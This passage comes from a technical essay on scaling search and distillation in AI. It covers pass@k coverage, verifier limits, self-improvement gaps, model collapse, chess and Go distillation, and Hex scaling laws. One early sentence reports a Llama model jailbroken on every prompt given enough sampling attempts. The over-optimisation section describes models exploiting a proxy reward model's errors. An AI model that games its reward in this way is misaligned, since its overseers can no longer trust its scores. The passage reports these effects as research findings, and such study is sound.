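Brown and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model reached 82.9% coverage on MATH after 100 attempts and 98.44% after 10,000, which implies $b\approx0.54$. Halving the failure rate then takes about 3.6 times as many attempts. The odds of solving a problem at least once grow as $k^b$, so each tenfold increase in attempts adds about 215 Elo points on the scale of the previous section, with no sign of a limit.

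Some benchmarks contain no very hard problems. One Llama model was jailbroken (made to produce text that its developers trained it to refuse) on all 159 prompts within the sampling budget, and its resistance fell faster than any power law as attempts increased. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) proves that the decline is this fast whenever the density of success rates falls to zero quickly enough as the success rate approaches zero.

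### Problems that search never solves

If a fraction $\pi_0$ of the problems has $p=0$, the failure rate approaches $\pi_0$ instead of zero, and coverage levels off at $1-\pi_0$. In practice, a tiny $p$ is effectively zero, although in principle a language model gives every possible text some probability and would eventually solve every problem with unlimited sampling.

The research group Epoch AI offers a crude model of why such probabilities occur. If a solution has ten steps and the model gets each right half the time, it succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts and needs 709 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. With 40 steps, it needs about 760 billion attempts for the same chance. But if training raised the success rate per step from 50% to 80%, the 40-step problem would need only about 5,200. Under these assumptions, a moderate improvement in the model can bring a problem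 within reach when no practical amount of search could, which is the case for alternating search with training. However, the improvement has to come from other problems, since a problem that the model never solves supplies no correct answer to learn from.

We cannot distinguish a small $p$ from zero by experiment. In Brown and colleagues' data, the larger Llama 3 model never passed 87 of the 140 CodeContests problems in 10,000 attempts. This is compatible with success rates of up to about 0.03% on those problems, and some of the failures may be due to errors in the checker. When they ran known correct solutions through the tests, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected at least one. On GSM8K, the only problem the larger model never solved had a wrong answer key.

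Coverage beyond the number of attempts actually made is harder to predict than the smooth curves suggest. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, criticise the usual practice of fitting a straight line to pass@k on logarithmic axes. The points come from the same samples, so they are not independent, and the true power law may appear only at values of $k$ that nobody has measured. In the Llama 3 example, extending the curve through the results at 100 and 10,000 attempts back to one attempt gives 11%, but the model's real score is about 27%. Kazdan and colleagues instead fit a beta distribution to the success rates and allocate more of the samples to hard problems, which gave better forecasts in their tests.

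Singh and Singh (2026) showed in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that any such forecast depends on its assumptions about the hardest problems. They constructed two benchmarks for which 64 attempts per problem would give exactly the same distribution of results, although failures fall as $1/(k+1)$ on one and eventually fall exponentially on the other. Only more attempts per problem, not more problems, can distinguish the two. In four sets of Brown and colleagues' data, 16 attempts per problem left the failure rate at 1,000 attempts uncertain by factors ranging from 1.5 to more than 2,600. In one case, GSM8K, the beta distribution understated the remaining failures at least 85-fold.

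### Plateaus in newer models

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard problems written by expert mathematicians. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) describes 32 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 on the benchmark's 290 standard problems. The share of problems solved at least once rose from 29% with one run to 46% with 32, but the gain from each doubling of runs shrank from 5.4 points to 1.5. Under a log-linear law, the gain would have stayed constant. Epoch AI then picked ten unsolved problems and sampled each 100 more times without success. It estimated that GPT-5 would level off below 50%, and that all the models of the time together would stay below 70%.

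A June 2026 revision of the benchmark addressed errors in 42% of its problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, so wrong answers in the key may explain part of the plateau. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 then scored 87% on the standard problems, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model it is named after scored 98% on a separate, harder set. Running GPT-5 on the corrected problems would show how much of the old plateau came from the model. Whatever the cause, the limit on searching with GPT-5 did not apply to these later models.

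Other measurements from 2026 show that the gain from extra attempts depends heavily on the problems. *Blind Spots* (2026) tested AI agents on tasks done by typing commands into a computer. A model with 9 billion parameters solved 84.0% of one task set within 32 attempts, while the much stronger GLM-5.2 solved 72.8% in one. With 32 attempts each, GLM-5.2 still led by 8 percentage points. On the hard problems in *CurveShift* (2026), older models succeeded in 3.8% of single attempts and solved only 7.0% of the problems within ten. A simulation with independent attempts had predicted 19.6%, but the models kept failing on the same problems. Newer models solved 27.6% in one attempt. In *OProver* (2026), a single system for formal proofs soon gained less from extra attempts on an easier benchmark, but its gains stayed fairly steady on PutnamBench, where it had more left to solve.

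### Finding an answer and recognising it

Higher coverage improves results only if something can pick out the correct attempt. A proof checker can do this, as can an answer key during training. Without either, systems commonly pick the most frequent answer or the attempt that a trained scorer (a reward model) rates highest.

Voting and reward models both level off early. When Brown and colleagues raised the number of attempts on MATH from 100 to 10,000, the smaller Llama 3 model's coverage rose by 15.5 points, but the best result from voting or a reward model rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. The reward model's failure is more surprising than voting's. Brown and colleagues read 105 of the Llama model's correct GSM8K solutions and found sound reasoning in over 90% of them, even on problems the model rarely solved, so a better scorer would have had something to detect.

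Bay and Yearick (2026) explain in *When More Sampling Hurts* why voting stops improving. As the number of attempts grows, the vote settles on the model's most common answer, so accuracy approaches the share of problems on which that answer is correct. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and other wrong answers the rest of the time. With thousands of attempts, at least one is almost certain to be right, but the vote almost always picks the wrong answer. Bay and Yearick examined a public set of 256 attempts per problem by a one-billion-parameter model on a set of MATH problems. At least one attempt was correct on 88% of the problems, while voting accuracy stopped at 45%, with most of that accuracy reached by 64 attempts.

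A specially trained scorer can still limit the gains from more attempts. On hard geometry problems in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), going from 8 to 16 attempts raised coverage from 60.3% to 68.9%, but raised accuracy with a learned selector only from 37.9% to 38.0%. Using a larger model to write the solutions raised coverage by 2.8 points and accuracy by 0.6 points, within the margin of error.

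The effect on training data follows from a short calculation. Suppose that a checker accepts correct answers with probability $t$ and wrong ones with probability $e$. If the model is right with probability $p$, the share of accepted answers that are correct is

$$p'=\frac{p\,t}{p\,t+(1-p)\,e},\qquad\text{or, as odds,}\qquad\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{t}{e}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A good checker might accept every correct answer and 1% of the wrong ones. On a problem that the model solves half the time, 99% of the accepted answers would then be correct. This falls to 50% if the model solves the problem once in 100 attempts, and 9% if it solves it once in 1,000. More attempts produce more accepted answers, but the share that are correct stays the same. The hardest problems, which need the most search, therefore also need the most reliable checker. This is one reason to expect the loop to work better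 for formal proofs than for essays.

### When the model is its own checker

Most tasks have no answer key, so researchers have asked whether a model can judge its own attempts. That only helps if it judges better than it writes. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, defined the generation–verification gap to measure this:

$$\text{gap}=J(\text{answers the model accepts})-J(\text{all its answers}),$$

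where $J$ is average accuracy. They sampled 128 answers per problem from models of several families and asked the same model to assess each one. The gap is roughly the most that a round of training on accepted answers can add, apart from side effects such as learning to format answers correctly.

The smallest models had no gap because their judgements were too poor to improve on their own answers. Among larger models, the gap grew when each gain was measured against the room left for improvement. With some ways of asking for the judgement, this relative gap rose steadily, roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of pretraining compute. By this measure, a better base model has more to gain from self-improvement.

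The gain from filtering depended on the task as well as the model. On small sudoku puzzles, which are easier to check than to solve, filtering by a model with 72 billion parameters raised accuracy from 9% to 26%, but models a tenth that size or smaller gained nothing. On trivia questions, the gain was below one percentage point at every size. Song and colleagues suggest that checking a fact takes the same knowledge as recalling it.

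Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found in *The Future of Facts* that this is only partly right. They taught 150 invented facts to eight open models and tested them throughout training. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it, and this gap usually closed as training continued. GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 showed the same progression on real data, from thinly covered lottery numbers to widely published stock indices. A gap can therefore exist, but mainly for facts that a model has half learned. Davidson and colleagues also found a problem for any model that filters its own answers. After training on a changed fact, models gave the new answer but confirmed both the old and new answers as correct.

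In self-rewarding training, a model's own verdicts guide each round. Song and colleagues tried this on GSM8K with models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, and the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, equally fast at every size. The odds formula may explain why. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time and accepts 90% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. One round of filtering triples the odds and raises accuracy to 67%. If its errors of judgement were independent between rounds, a second round would raise accuracy to 86%. But if it always gives the same verdict on the same answer, the first round has already removed everything it would reject, and the second adds nothing. The gap can therefore grow with pretraining and still collapse over rounds, because a stronger model starts with more to gain but soon uses it up.

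In Song and colleagues' experiment, the model's answers also became less varied. Pass@k rose with each round for small $k$ but fell for large $k$, perhaps because the model failed to recognise correct answers it rarely gave. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) likewise links the plateau to falling diversity.

Later work shows that better feedback can help a model improve past such a plateau. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) starts with a model that had stopped improving under reinforcement learning on checked answers, at a pass rate of 23.7%. The researchers trained it to revise its solutions in response to criticism, and compared its own criticism with that of a separately trained checker.

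| Training | First answer | After 20 rounds of criticism and revision |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| Plus revision, with the model's own criticism | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| Plus revision, with the trained checker | 31.2% | 43.3% |

The first plateau was therefore a limit of the method. Most of the improvement did not require the trained checker, but the checker's advantage grew over the rounds of revision. These results come from only one round of training, so they do not contradict Song and colleagues' finding that repeated rounds eventually stop producing gains.

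Small models still have trouble improving themselves. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), a model with 1 billion parameters often changed correct solutions into wrong ones while revising. A model with 4 billion improved itself on logic puzzles with two or three characters, but could not progress to puzzles with six to eight without being given correct answers. The paper also cites successful self-improvement in models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, so the minimum size probably depends on the task and model family.

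### Optimising against a flawed scorer

Training a language model against a learned scorer can eventually make its results worse, an effect researchers call over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studies this with a large "gold" reward model that stands in for human judgement. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's labels, optimised a language model against a proxy, and tracked the gold score. Both scores rose at first, but beyond some point the language model increasingly exploited the proxy's errors and the gold score fell.

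For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})},$$

where $R$ is the gain in the gold score and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far training has moved the model's distribution of answers from where it started. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. Setting the derivative $\alpha-\beta-\beta\log d$ to zero puts the peak at

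$$d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1},\qquad R(d^*)=\beta\,d^*.$$

With the made-up values $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, the gain peaks at 1.36 when $d=2.7$ and falls to zero at $d=7.4$. At that point the model is no better than before training, although its proxy score may be high.

The formula's constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so it could predict the gold score for proxies of other sizes. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original model did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance from it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, so dropping the reward model does not remove the problem.

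*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) adds the amount of data behind the scorer. With $M$ comparisons to train the proxy and a permitted divergence of $K$, performance grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}.$$

This formula levels off where the older one falls. It very closely fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Once data are the limit, further optimisation is useless, and adding data helps slowly. Doubling the gain requires quadrupling $\log M$, so a project with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion.

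These results do not apply to a checker that is always right, because the proxy and the true goal are then the same. Software tests fall between a perfect checker and the proxies in these results. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that could give different verdicts on the same solution. A loop that trains on every solution that passes will also train on some that passed by chance.

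### Training without any filter

Without a checker, each model trains on an unfiltered sample of its predecessor's output. The first section showed that the average training signal is then zero and only random drift remains. Over many rounds, that drift eliminates rare answers until little variety remains. Suppose that a model gives some rare answer 1% of the time, and that its successor learns the exact frequencies in a sample of 100 texts. The chance that the answer is missing from the sample is $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. If it is missing, the successor never gives that answer, and no later model can recover it.

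This is a simple form of model collapse, the degradation of models trained on model output. Song and colleagues cite experiments that observed it, and others in which a reliable checker prevented it. Keeping real data in the mix also helps, as a small change to the example shows. If a share $\lambda$ of every training set comes from the original data, in which the rare answer had frequency $p_0$, its frequency in the next model is

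$$p_{n+1}=\lambda p_0+(1-\lambda)\hat p_n,$$

where $\hat p_n$ is its frequency in the latest sample. This can never fall below $\lambda p_0$. With 20% real data, the answer that started at 1% always keeps at least 0.2%, and later samples can bring it back.

A checker gives weaker protection than real data. It removes wrong answers, but a finite sample can still miss a rare correct method by chance. Song and colleagues measured a fall in pass@k at large $k$, which shows that a filtered loop can lose correct answers too.

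## The distillation step: how much of a search a network can absorb

Search improves a model permanently only if the model learns to produce the better answers without searching. Researchers test this by switching the search off after training and measuring how far performance falls, and in games it falls a lot.

### Strength with and without search

Silver and colleagues tested the final version of AlphaGo Zero, which trained for 40 days on 29 million games, with and without search. With five seconds of search per move, its Elo rating was 5,185. When it played the move its network gave the highest probability, without searching, its rating was 3,055. AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 using a search spread over 176 GPUs, was rated 3,144 in the same tournament. A single pass through AlphaGo Zero's network was therefore almost as strong as AlphaGo Fan with search, but 2,130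 points weaker than AlphaGo Zero with search.

Braun (2026) measured the difference at several search budgets in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*. The AlphaZero-style program has 6.32 million parameters and learned chess from random play in two and a half days, on a machine with eight consumer graphics cards. Renting the machine cost $43. Braun rated the program in matches against the engine Stockfish 13, which searched a fixed amount for each move.

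| Searches per move | Elo | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

The total gap of 1,593 points overstates what the network failed to learn, because its training games used 300 to 600 simulations per move, not 100,000. Interpolating between the rows for 100 and 1,000 simulations gives a 600-simulation player a rating of about 2,820. By this rough estimate, the network fell about 1,160 points short of the searches it learned from, and the other 430 points came from searching more deeply than in training.

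The size of the gap also depends on how the move is chosen from the network's outputs. AlphaZero's network produces move probabilities and an estimate of how the game will end. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested each output separately in a tournament of chess programs. The network was rated 1,777 when it played by move probabilities and 1,992 when it played by outcome estimates, compared with 2,470 for the full program with 400 simulations. For Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design, the three ratings were 2,292, 2,418 and 2,858. A network therefore contains more information about a position than its most probable move shows. But choosing by outcome estimates means evaluating the position after every legal move, which is already a very shallow search.

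The network and the searching player can both keep improving despite a large gap between them. The gap is a warning sign when the network stops learning from it. In a late continuation of Braun's training, 28 successive ratings over about nine hours, at 64 searches per move, averaged 2,374 in the first half and 2,377 in the second. Search was still adding hundreds of points to the network's play, so it was still finding better moves, and the bottleneck was more likely the learning. The training targets may also be part of the problem, because a search of 600 simulations is itself unreliable. In one test, it chose the same move as a 10,000-simulation search in only 72% of positions.

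### Why part of the search is lost

A network has to cover every kind of position with a limited number of parameters, whereas a search only has to work out the position on the board. Braun trained a much smaller network of 470,000 parameters on 20 million stored positions. Even with 100,000 searches per move, it rated 2,873, slightly below the main network with 1,000 searches. A network larger than the main one caught up with it but did not clearly overtake it, either because size had stopped being the limit or because the larger network trained too briefly.

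The network also does the same amount of computation in every position. A search of 100,000 simulations can evaluate tens of thousands of positions before one move, using what it has found so far to choose each one. Distillation trains the network to reach the same conclusion in one evaluation. This is easiest when the answer depends on patterns visible on the board, and hardest when it depends on a long, exact sequence of moves. One such sequence in Go is the "ladder", a chase that can run across the whole board. Silver and colleagues were surprised that AlphaGo Zero learned ladders only late in training, although human beginners learn them early. A beginner can follow the chase move by move, while the network has to evaluate the outcome with a fixed number of layers. More training can replace some search, and researchers have measured this trade-off in board games, but training cannot add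 steps to a single evaluation.

Rare positions cause a third kind of loss. Training minimises the average error, and a mistake in a position that occurs once in 10,000 moves adds little to that average, but it can lose a game. A network that blunders on 1% of its moves gets through a 40-move game without a blunder only 67% of the time. If search cuts the blunder rate to 0.1%, that figure rises to 96%, although the network chooses equally good moves with and without search at least 99% of the time.

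Braun accidentally showed what happens when the training data lacks a kind of position altogether. To save compute, an earlier version of the program left out the ends of very long games. The network then struggled to finish games it was winning, and around 30% of games reached the length limit. The program gave these unfinished games an estimated result, often a poor one, and used it as the training target for positions throughout the game, so the missing endgames also damaged the network's judgement of earlier positions. The program recovered after Braun restored the endgames and made several other changes at about the same time.

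### Distilling a chess engine

In both programs above, the network learned from a search that was still improving. Ruoss and colleagues instead used a strong, fixed teacher, the chess engine Stockfish 16, to test how closely a network can imitate it when given plenty of data. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in every position, spending 50 milliseconds per move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would take a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years.

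They then trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict the estimates. The network rates every legal move and plays the one it rates highest, without examining the opponent's possible replies.

| Player | Tournament Elo | Elo against bots on Lichess | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, 9 million parameters | 2,025 | 2,054 | 88.9% |
| Network, 136 million | 2,259 | 2,156 | 94.5% |
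| Network, 270 million | 2,299 | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16, the teacher | 2,711 | 2,713 | 99.8% |

Against humans, the largest network reached a Lichess rating of 2,895 in fast games, which is grandmaster level. It could not have done this by memorising positions, because almost every new game soon reaches positions that no earlier game contained, and only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data. It had learned something general from the engine's searches. But its tournament rating was still 412 points below the engine's, which implies an expected score of about 9% in a match between them.

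It is unclear whether a larger network would close this gap. In the tournament, growing the network from 9 to 136 million parameters added about 60 points per doubling, and growing it to 270 million added 40, which looks like diminishing returns. Against bots on Lichess, the same steps added 26 points per doubling and then 143, which looks like increasing returns. Three sizes are too few to establish either trend. If each further doubling added 40 points, closing the gap would take about ten doublings, to roughly 280 billion parameters. Ruoss and colleagues leave open whether scale would be enough or the network needs a different design.

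Larger networks also needed more data. Networks of 7 million parameters or more overfitted when trained on 10,000 games but not on 100,000 or a million, and accuracy rose with the amount of data at every network size. The number of layers also mattered a great deal, but additional steps of computation stopped helping at about 16 layers. Among networks with the same number of parameters, puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with 2 layers, 40.5% with 4, 79.5% with 8, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. The deeper networks were also narrower, which may have cancelled out some of the benefit of adding layers.

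How much of the search the teacher passed on also made a large difference. A network trained on the value of every legal move solved 83% of the puzzles, while one trained only on the best move solved 66%. Much of the advantage came from having more examples, because a typical position has about 30 legal moves and only one best move. This is a reason to expect distillation to work better in chess than in mathematics, where a checker often gives a single verdict on a whole solution.

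Some of the network's failures came mainly from its input and training data, not from the difficulty of imitating a search. It received only the current position, so it could not detect when a move would repeat a position for the third time and allow a draw. It also sometimes failed to finish games it was winning. The training data gave every forced checkmate a 100% chance of winning, so nothing in training favored a mate in three moves over a mate in five, and the network sometimes switched between plans until it no longer had a win. For games on Lichess, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the top moves in such positions, so the rating of 2,895 includes a little help from a search.

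A chess master who studied the games also found occasional tactical mistakes, as one would expect from a player that does not check the opponent's replies. Bots may punish these mistakes more reliably than humans do, which could explain part of the 600-point difference between the network's two Lichess ratings. Humans also tend to resign lost games, so the network has fewer chances to lose a won position.

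A student that learns only to imitate Stockfish is unlikely to play much better than Stockfish, a limit that self-play does not have. When neither used search, Leela's outcome estimates, which were learned through self-play, rated 119 points higher than the largest transformer. This is consistent with the idea that repeated rounds can achieve more than a single transfer from a strong engine, but Leela's advantage may also come from receiving the game history and having a network designed for chess.

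### Turning searches into written reasoning

A language model can avoid the limit of one fixed computation per answer by writing out intermediate steps, since each new token brings another pass through the network. It can therefore learn a procedure for comparing options as well as the search's conclusion. Molfetta and colleagues tried to teach such a procedure with records of board-game searches:

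1. Train a separate network by self-play for each of four small games: Connect Four, Domineering, a simplified Othello and Tic-Tac-Chess.
2. Run a search of 50 simulations in many positions. Record the chosen move, the visit shares and estimated values of the alternatives, and the moves that might follow.
3. Replay every record under the rules of the game, and discard any that cannot be reproduced.
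4. Write the rest out as reasoning, which compares the chosen move with a leading alternative, describes the resulting positions and ends with the choice.

This gave about 15,600 examples, a fifth of which were instead simple questions about the board, such as which moves were legal. The language model then either imitated the written searches directly or learned through on-policy self-distillation, in which a copy of the model given the search guided a student given only the board.

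In a control experiment, the researchers replaced the searches with moves and short explanations from a program that followed simple rules without searching. The results for Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, show how much each part contributed.

| Training | Average on six mathematics benchmarks | Unfamiliar games won |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1 | 15% |
| Direct imitation of written searches | 30.3 | 20% |
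| Self-distillation, rule-following program | 33.9 | 35% |
| Self-distillation, written searches | 36.6 | 45% |

The full method raised the mathematics average by 12.5 points, but the control raised it by 9.8 without any search, so the search itself accounts for only about 2.7 points. Variety in the games may matter as much. When Molfetta and colleagues trained for the same number of steps on five other games, each with nine rule variants, the average reached 39.2.

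The gains also depended on the model. With its reasoning mode off, the larger Qwen3-8B improved from 48.3 to 51.4, only 0.4 points more than with the control. With the mode on, it went from 74.9 to 75.0. Llama-3.1-8B started lowest, at 19.5, and fell to 19.2, so a low starting score was not enough for the method to work. Qwen3-4B-Base is the only one of these models not trained to follow instructions, so some of its improvement may have come from learning to use abilities it already had, such as reasoning step by step before giving an answer in the requested form.

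The experiment is evidence that written searches can teach a model something beyond what it learns from the games. But it tested only a single transfer from outside experts, so it doesn't show that further rounds would teach the model more.

### What happens when the student catches up

On-policy self-distillation also lets researchers measure the teacher's advantage before training. Teacher and student are the same model, so the advantage is the difference in its accuracy with and without the extra information. *A Predictive Law for On-Policy Self-Distillation From World Feedback* (He, Sieber and Saponati, 2026) tests whether this gap predicts how much the student will gain.

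They used programming problems and six versions of the teacher's prompt. One version added nothing, while others added general advice, error messages from a failed attempt, or a correct solution from another attempt at the same problem. They measured the gap for each version, then trained the student for 50 steps. For Qwen3-8B, the gains plotted against the gap lay close to a straight line with a slope of 1.49 that passed almost exactly through the origin. A teacher without an advantage therefore taught the student essentially nothing, as the algebra for a model copying itself predicts.

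The researchers then kept the most informative prompt, a correct solution plus error messages, and compared four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The fitted line was

$$\text{gain}\approx1.508\times\text{starting gap}-0.016,$$

with both quantities as fractions. A teacher that starts 10 percentage points ahead would produce a gain of about 13.5 points. The law is useful because measuring the gap is cheap, while a training run took about 20 hours.

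A slope above 1 means that the student finished above the teacher's starting level. This is possible because the teacher improves too: its parameters slowly follow the student's. Suppose that the teacher gains $m$ points for every point the student gains. If the starting gap is $g_0$ and the student has gained $G$, the remaining gap is

$$g=g_0-(1-m)\,G.$$

Learning stops when the gap reaches zero, so the student's total gain is

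$$G=\frac{g_0}{1-m}.$$

With a fixed teacher, $m=0$ and the student gains exactly the starting gap. A slope of 1.5 corresponds to $m=1/3$. If $m$ were 1 or more, the gap would never close, and the gains could continue until something else stopped them.

The model is too simple to explain all the results. For another language model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, the slope was only 0.66, less than even a fixed teacher would give if the student caught up completely. Training may have stopped too early, or the student may have been unable to absorb everything. He and colleagues also used more random sampling to measure the gap than the gain, which could distort either slope. The Olmo line seems to be based on only three prompts, judging by its reported significance level. Tests on a 14-billion-parameter model were inconclusive, so the law may not extend to larger models.

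Still, the formula identifies what to measure in a search-and-distil loop. The teacher there is the network plus its search, so $m$ is the number of Elo points that the searching player gains when the network alone gains one. In the tournament run by Ruoss and colleagues, Leela rated 515 points above AlphaZero when both played from their move probabilities alone, and 388 points above it when both used 400 simulations. As a crude estimate, that would make $m$ about 0.75. By the formula, a network could then gain four times the starting gap between it and its search before it caught up. Two separately developed programs cannot establish the true value, and draws compress the ratings of strong players, which makes $m$ look smaller. Successive versions of one program would give a better estimate.

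Progress can end whether or not the gap between student and teacher closes. In He and colleagues' experiments, the student's accuracy converged towards the teacher's, leaving less and less to learn. Late in Braun's training, the gap was still large, but the network had almost stopped learning from its teacher. Giving the teacher better information would help in the first case, but the second calls for changes to the student or its training data. Braun suggests testing a larger network, deeper searches during training, fresher games and a larger store of past positions.

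### Copying without new information

Training a network on its own unfiltered answers gives no signal on average, yet researchers have repeatedly found that a network trained on its own predictions becomes more accurate. Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, explained why this happens and why the improvement does not last. In their procedure, a model learns from labelled data, its predictions replace the labels, and a new model learns from those predictions. Each model must be as smooth as possible while matching its labels to within a set tolerance.

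The labels can be split into components, from broad patterns to fine detail. Each round multiplies a component by

$$\frac{d}{d+c},$$

where $d$ is large for patterns that a smooth function fits easily, and $c>0$ sets the strength of the smoothing. The table shows how much of two components survives if $c$ stays at 0.1.

| Rounds | Broad pattern, $d=1$ | Fine detail, $d=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 50% |
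| 3 | 75% | 13% |
| 10 | 39% | 0.1% |

If most of the fine detail is noise, the first rounds remove more noise than useful information, and the model improves. Later rounds also destroy the real pattern. In the full theory, $c$ changes from round to round, and the model eventually predicts zero everywhere. In a small example with noisy points from a sine curve, this happened after four rounds. If the model had to fit its labels exactly, $c$ would be zero and every round would reproduce the same model, consistent with the earlier algebra.

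The theory strictly covers only simple regression models, but Mobahi and colleagues found the same rise and fall in image-recognition networks over more than ten rounds. Earlier researchers had stopped after one or two rounds, while accuracy was still improving. The initial gain is therefore a one-time benefit of smoothing, and researchers who run only a short experiment could mistake it for the start of a sustained trend.

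Training on search results can come close to this kind of copying if the search is too shallow to change the network's first guess. Braun trained a component to predict which positions needed deep searches, so that the program could save compute on the others. On average, the resulting targets were closer to those of a very deep search than targets from a fixed search budget would have been, but the networks trained on them were 60 to 100 Elo points weaker. More than a third of positions had received only about 36% of the normal search, and their targets were close to what the network already predicted. Braun suggests that a network can learn little from such targets even when they are accurate.

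Even when training data contain outside information, using more compute on the same data can make a model worse. *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation* (Barseghyan, Vanyan and colleagues, 2026) studied networks that learn from unlabelled images. A student network learns to match a teacher network's output for differently altered versions of the same picture, and the teacher changes as training proceeds. The researchers then tested how well the learned features could classify new images.

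On a collection of 51 million satellite images, accuracy fell by 1.63 percentage points as training increased from about one pass through the data to eight. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs used here without the labels, accuracy rose from 65.3% to 67.4% as training increased from 50 to 100 million image presentations, then fell to 66.3% at 400 million. But on a small sample of frames from videos people filmed while going about their daily lives, accuracy kept rising over the same range.

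Repetition alone cannot explain the declines. Training on a random 1.5% of the satellite images for more than 500 passes gave 92.1% accuracy, compared with 88.5% for the full collection with the same compute. Barseghyan and colleagues suggest that the smaller sample may leave out some unhelpful images, but their experiments cannot separate this from the effect of repetition. They ran each training configuration only once, so small differences may be noise.

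The results were also hard to predict. The researchers fitted four scaling laws to runs of up to 50 million presentations and used them to forecast longer runs. The best law depended on the data. On ImageNet, a law based on compute alone was off by about 5 percentage points on average, while the researchers' own law, which also accounts for the number of different images and how often they repeat, was off by more than 9. Their law did better than the alternatives on the satellite images.

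Self-play does not rely on a fixed dataset because each round generates new games. Braun's program allowed four training uses for each new position and paused training when new games came too slowly to stay within that limit. In an earlier run, playing strength kept rising after the network's accuracy on a fixed set of positions had largely levelled off.

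## The whole loop in board games

Board games are the simplest setting for studying how search and distillation work together. The rules determine the correct result of every game, and self-play always supplies new positions. Some small games also have programs that play perfectly, so researchers can check whether a plateau comes from the training method or from the game itself.

### Hex on seven board sizes

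Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained AlphaZero-style programs to play Hex. Two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their two sides wins. Hex works on a board of any size, so Jones could make the game harder without changing its rules. The experiment had four steps:

1. Train about 200 models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged from one layer with a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons, and each move used a tree search of 64 nodes (positions examined).
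2. Save snapshots of the models as they train, 2,800 in all.
3. Have every snapshot play 1,024 games against every other snapshot for the same board, and calculate Elo ratings from the results.
4. Play the best models against MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, and set MoHex's rating to zero.

On this scale, a perfect player rates zero and all others rate lower. The best models matched MoHex on every board. Training took about 500 hours of computing in total on consumer graphics cards.

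Each training run followed an S-curve. The model played almost randomly at first, then improved quickly, then levelled off. But the compute frontier, the best rating that any of the models reached with a given amount of training compute, kept rising in a nearly straight line until it hit perfect play. For a board with $b$ rows and training compute $C$ in FLOP, the sloping part of the fitted frontier is

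$$\text{Elo}=510\log_{10}C-430\,b-4400.$$

The table shows what Jones's fit implies for four of the boards.

| Board | Elo of random play | Compute for perfect play (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | −240 | $1.4\times10^{11}$ |
| 5×5 | −780 | $7.0\times10^{12}$ |
| 7×7 | −1,320 | $3.4\times10^{14}$ |
| 9×9 | −1,860 | $1.6\times10^{16}$ |

Ten times the compute adds about 500 Elo points on every board. A model with twice its opponent's compute should therefore win about 70% of the games, which Jones rounds to two thirds. Jones points out that the same player would win exactly two thirds of the time in a simple contest where each player draws random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number wins. Every number is equally likely to be the highest, so a player with twice as many numbers wins two games in three. Perhaps a Hex player likewise has a pool of strategies proportional to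 its compute, but Jones warns that the match may be a coincidence.

Each extra row multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by $10^{430/510}$, or about 7. The number of possible positions grows far faster. Going from 8×8 to 9×9 adds 17 cells, each of which can be empty or hold either player's token, so the number of arrangements rises by a factor of $3^{17}$, about 129 million. The networks must therefore be learning patterns that apply to many positions.

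If the rate holds on larger boards, the compute needed for perfect play still becomes prohibitive. A 19×19 board has ten more rows than the largest one Jones tested, so perfect play would take about 280 million times as much compute. The limit would come from the compute budget, since ten times the compute would still add 500 Elo points.

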